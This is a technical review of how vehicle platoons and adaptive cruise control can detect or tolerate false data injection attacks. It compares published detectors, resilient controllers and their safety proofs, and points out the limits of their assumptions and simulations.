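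*Distributed attack-resilient platooning against false data injection* reports the closest physical test, which ran the full method on a team of scaled-down, car-like robots. The method is a controller that combines messages with data from on-board sensors. Such a test includes real sensor noise and delays, which many simulations simplify, but it cannot reproduce a truck's weight, its brake delay or the positioning errors of a motorway drive at 100 km/h.

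Testing for false alarms would be much safer than testing with attacks. Engineers could run a detector in a platoon of uncompromised vehicles, without letting it control them, and count how often it raised an alarm during ordinary braking and joins, on hills and in tunnels. To test the separation, they could trigger the alarm by hand on a closed track, starting with large gaps. Only the last stage, in which a vehicle sends false data to a close follower, would carry a serious risk of collision.

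## What can be proved about detection and tolerant controllers

Unlike a simulation, a mathematical proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has simulated, but it guarantees nothing if an assumption fails. For a car with ordinary ACC, a proof shows that a perfect and fast detector prevents collisions, provided the gap is about ten times as long as in a Ploeg platoon. Tolerant controllers limit the effect of false data without a classifier. Most proofs about them guarantee that spacing errors stay within some limit, but that limit may be larger than the gap.

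### Emergency braking after an alarm

*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu, 2026) adds a yes-or-no detector to a car with ACC. The usual ACC formula controls the car while the detector detects no intrusion. After an alarm, the car brakes at a fixed rate. The attacker falsifies the car's own speed reading on its internal network, not a radio message, and the car is not in a platoon.

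ACC systems often smooth the speed reading with a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate by a fraction K of each error. Ben Othmane and colleagues calculated how large a false reading must be to push the estimate past a critical speed, at which the distance that ACC requires exceeds the actual gap:

false reading > (critical speed − (1 − K) × current estimate) / K

With K = 0.2, an estimate of 25 m/s and a critical speed of 28 m/s, a single false reading would have to exceed 40 m/s to push the estimate above the critical speed. A steady false reading of 29 m/s does so after seven readings. The filter stops isolated extreme values but not small, persistent errors, which is the reason for adding a detector.

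The proof starts from the distance that ACC keeps at speed v:

safe distance = h × v + v² / (2a)

Here h is the headway and a is the braking rate. The car covers h × v before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking to a stop. With h = 1.5 s and a = 3.4 m/s², both typical values according to the paper, the safe distance at 100 km/h is 42 + 113 = 155 m.

The main conditions are:

- The detector has an accuracy of 1.0.
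- The alarm comes less than h seconds after the attack starts.
- The alarm stays on, so the car keeps braking.
- The gap exceeds the safe distance when the attack starts.
- The vehicle ahead never reverses.
- The car does not exceed its initial speed before the alarm.

Before the alarm, the car drives for less than h seconds at a speed of at most v, so it covers less than h × v. The gap shrinks by no more than that distance, and at least v²/(2a) remains, which is enough to stop.

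The rest of the proof follows a safety margin while the car brakes:

margin = gap − v² / (2a)

The gap changes at the rate v_front − v. Braking at a constant deceleration a shrinks the stopping distance at the rate v. The v terms cancel, so the margin (the gap minus the stopping distance) grows at the rate v_front, which is never negative. The gap therefore stays larger than the stopping distance, even if the vehicle ahead stops almost instantly.

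### Whether detectors and platoons meet the conditions

A platoon does not meet the distance condition, because its gaps at 100 km/h are 5 to 16 m instead of the required 155 m. Platoons can drive this close only because the vehicle ahead also needs some distance to stop. A version of the theorem for platoons would have to assume a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake, and the detector would have much less time.

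The time limit is realistic for an ACC car. The Brescia detectors usually react within half a second, but they examine radio messages rather than a car's own speed readings, so this shows only that detection that fast is achievable.

No detector described so far has perfect accuracy. Ben Othmane and colleagues call perfect accuracy "not fully realistic" and say that researchers commonly report 0.97 to 0.99. Eslami and Pirani found conditions under which anomaly detectors cannot detect some manipulation, so perfect detection may be impossible in some platoons.

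With an imperfect detector, the guarantee holds only with some probability, which Ben Othmane and colleagues do not calculate. If errors were independent, a detector that catches 97% of false readings would miss three in a row about once in 37,000 attempts. But errors can repeat, as they did when the first Brescia network missed replay attacks. Ben Othmane and colleagues also simulated detectors with accuracies from 0.1 to 1.0. The time until a crash increased with accuracy, most clearly above about 0.95, but their graph shows only one run for each setting.

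The proof depends on high accuracy only to rule out missed attacks. A false alarm cannot make the car hit the vehicle ahead, but the brakes would then stay on until the car stopped on the road, which takes about 8 s from 100 km/h. The theorem does not cover the traffic behind.

The condition that the car must not speed up before the alarm is also restrictive, because it excludes the more dangerous error, a false speed that is too low. By the paper's formulas, that error makes ACC accelerate, while a false speed that is too high makes it brake. Ben Othmane and colleagues nevertheless report a simulated collision after a falsely high speed, a result that does not follow from the formulas.

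The proof can be extended to a car that accelerates before the alarm, but the alarm must then come sooner. For a car accelerating at 2 m/s² from 100 km/h, the same 155 m is enough only if the alarm comes within about 0.9 s instead of 1.5 s.

### The case for controllers that need no classifier

A tolerant controller does not have to classify messages as true or false, so it needs no labelled examples of attacks and cannot break up the platoon with a false alarm. It can also start to correct an error before the evidence is strong enough for an alarm. If the correction works, the vehicles keep their short gaps and do not need the 23 s separation that the Brescia protocol requires.

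#### Limits on the true position and speed

*Resilient Interval Observer-Based Control for Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control under FDI Attack* (Ansari Bonab, Gedefaw and Khajenejad, 2026) combines radar with an interval observer. An observer is a program that estimates quantities a vehicle cannot measure directly. An interval observer gives a lower and an upper limit for each quantity instead of a single estimate. The true value always lies between these limits if the sensor noise and outside disturbances stay within known bounds.

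In this design, each follower receives the acceleration command of the car ahead by radio and corrects it:

command used = received command − estimated false part

A small neural network estimates the false part of the message rather than classifying the message. It learns while the car is driving, from the error in the gap and how fast that error changes. If the car ahead reports more acceleration than it delivers, the follower gets too close and the network adjusts its estimate. The method suits a compromised member because the evidence comes from how the car ahead moves. It also addresses false acceleration, for which switching to radar distance helps least.

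Ansari Bonab and colleagues prove that the spacing error eventually stays within a fixed limit if the false signal is limited in size and changes smoothly. In their simulation, the intended gap was 5 m and the false command jumped by 0.5 after 30 s, equivalent to an acceleration error of about 3.3 m/s² in their vehicle model. The follower collided without correction, but with correction its typical spacing error was 0.24 m with sensor noise and 0.20 m without noise.

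The position estimates are much worse. With noise, the typical error in the estimated position of the car ahead was 65, presumably in metres, compared with 2.8 without noise. The observer's equations use only the measured speed, so an error in the starting position never disappears and later errors add to it. A controller using this estimate could hardly keep a 5 m gap to within 0.24 m, so the simulation may have used the true distance for control. The limit in the proof also has no term for the position error. Using the distance measured by radar would be a sensible correction, but the proof would then need to include the radar's noise.

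#### False data of unlimited size

*Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) allows false data of any size on every radio link at once. "Switched" refers to the vehicles' engines, whose response changes with the gear or driving mode. The controller also estimates the false part of each value and subtracts it, but it gets the estimate from an additional check signal in the messages.

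The sender passes its true position, speed and acceleration through a simple filter. For a steady value x, measured relative to a reference point that moves with the platoon, the filter's output is gx. Suppose an attacker adds p to the value and q to the check signal. The receiver can then calculate:

mismatch = (gx + q) − g(x + p) = q − gp

This equation alone cannot determine both p and q, so the filter switches between two values of g on a schedule that the sender and receiver share. If p is 16 m and q is 4 m, the mismatch is −12 m for g = 1 and −28 m for g = 2. The two mismatches differ by 16 m, which is p, the false part of the position.

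The filter completes a cycle within 0.8 s. If the false data change little in that time, the estimate is accurate, and the proof gives this long-term limit:

remaining error ≤ c × fastest rate of change of the false data

The constant c depends on the design of the filter and the observer. The size of the false data does not matter, so the effect of a constant offset eventually disappears.

Eslami and Yu simulated seven followers at 20 m/s with an intended gap of 29 m. The oscillating attack shifted the reported positions by 20 m or more in each direction over about two minutes, and the growing attack added about 0.35 to 0.46 m every second.

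| False data on all links | Smallest gap, corrected | Smallest gap, uncorrected | Final error, corrected | Final error, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow oscillation | 25.9 m | 3.6 m | 5.0 | 140.2 |
| Steady growth | 25.9 m | 13.3 m | 1.6 | 105.5 |

The final error combines the errors in position, speed and acceleration for the worst-placed vehicle. The correction clearly helps the platoon keep its formation, but the vehicles did not collide without it either. The smallest gap was the same under both attacks, so something other than the false data, such as the starting positions, may have determined it.

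In a separate test with a constant attack on all links, Eslami and Yu compared their method with a controller that discards the most extreme message and averages the rest. The smallest gap was 9.4 m with that controller and 25.8 m with their method. Discarding outliers works only if enough of the other messages are true.

Sudden changes are much harder for the method to handle. If a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s keeps reporting the same position, the error grows by 20 m every second, more than 40 times as fast as in the growth test. A random position jumps with every message, which the proof excludes. Eslami and Yu introduced their false data gradually, over 2 or 12 s. With their settings, an initial estimation error is guaranteed to halve only about every 2.4 s, which is slow for a follower that has a second or two to react.

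The tests also used a headway of 1.2 s, the same as the ACC headway in the Brescia simulations. At 20 m/s, the Brescia formula gives an ACC gap of 26 m, slightly less than the 29 m in these tests. Vehicles this far apart could probably ignore the messages and use ACC. The method would be more valuable at shorter gaps, where Eslami and Yu have not tested it.

A more basic problem is that the proof requires the sender to calculate the check signal from its true movements. A compromised member that controls its own software knows the shared schedule and could base both the message and the check signal on the same false movements, so the receiver would find little or no mismatch. The method is better suited to an attacker who changes data on the way between vehicles, but digital signatures already largely stop such attacks. It could help against malware if the filter ran in a protected part of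 the car with its own access to the sensors.

### Bounded error and collision avoidance

Both proofs establish uniform ultimate boundedness, which means the errors eventually enter a certain range and stay there, though they can be larger at first. If the range is 6 m wide and the gap is 5 m, the controller meets its guarantee even if the vehicles collide. Eslami and Yu leave a proof of collision avoidance to future work and suggest control barrier functions as a possible method.

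A control barrier function measures how far a vehicle is from an unsafe state. In its simplest form, the controller must satisfy this condition:

rate of change of the safety margin ≥ −k × safety margin

The smaller the margin, the more slowly the vehicle may reduce it, so the margin cannot fall below zero. *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition in a tolerant controller with a collision-avoidance guarantee. The controller handles a lane change among human drivers while an attacker changes the car's own acceleration command. Applying the result to platoon messages would require a new proof, with realistic limits on braking and on the error in each estimate.

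### Costs in normal driving

In *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving*, Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2024) point out that tolerant controllers often sacrifice performance, such as string stability, even when nobody attacks the platoon, and that methods that switch controllers depend on a detector. They propose a way to avoid both problems.

A controller's formula can often be rewritten to use different sensors and still give the same command when all the data are true. For example, a Ploeg follower can use either the requested or the achieved acceleration of the car ahead. These versions react differently to false data, so Huisman and colleagues searched for the one that limits how far false signals of a given size can push the vehicle off course.

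The best version used all six available signals, but the original controller did better when the follower's own acceleration sensor had a simulated error. The optimisation reduces the overall range of possible disturbances without making one version best against every attack.

### Combining detection and tolerance

*Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (Huisman, Murguia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to build a detector into the controller. Four equivalent versions of the controller run in parallel, each using a different radio signal from the car ahead. If one version's command differs from the other three, the vehicle ignores that version. When the attack ends, the system resets the faulty version from a healthy one.

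The method preserves normal driving exactly if at most one of the four signals is false at a time and the switch is immediate. The vehicle also needs three independent measurements of the gap and of its own speed. In a ten-second simulation of two vehicles, the attacker repeatedly switched between signals without affecting the follower.

The simulation had no sensor noise. With noise, the four commands would never agree exactly, and Huisman and colleagues warn that the system could switch rapidly and become unstable. A compromised member poses a greater problem, because all four signals come from the same car. If that car falsifies them consistently, the four commands agree but are wrong, so a vote needs sources that a single attacker cannot control.

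| Approach | False data it covers | Guarantee | Cost in normal driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and emergency braking | the car's own speed reading | no collision with the vehicle ahead | very long gaps, and a full stop after a false alarm |
| Interval observer | the command from the car ahead | limited spacing error | slightly less accurate spacing than an earlier observer without noise |
| Check signal | any link, if the sender calculates the signal honestly | limited error in the formation | extra data and synchronised clocks |
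| Parallel controllers | one of four radio signals at a time | normal driving continues | duplicate signals and sensors |

A message classifier and a tolerant controller could also work together. The classifier can easily detect sudden jumps that the controller's estimator has difficulty following, and the estimator can more easily track slow drift that is hard to classify. The estimator could correct small errors at once, and a large or persistent error estimate could be additional evidence for an alarm.

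Nobody appears to have proved that combining a detector with a tolerant controller prevents collisions in a platoon. A proof would have to show that, from the first false message until the vehicles have separated, the remaining error stays smaller than the gap between them. It would also have to allow for missed attacks and for a car ahead braking hard while the gaps are still short.
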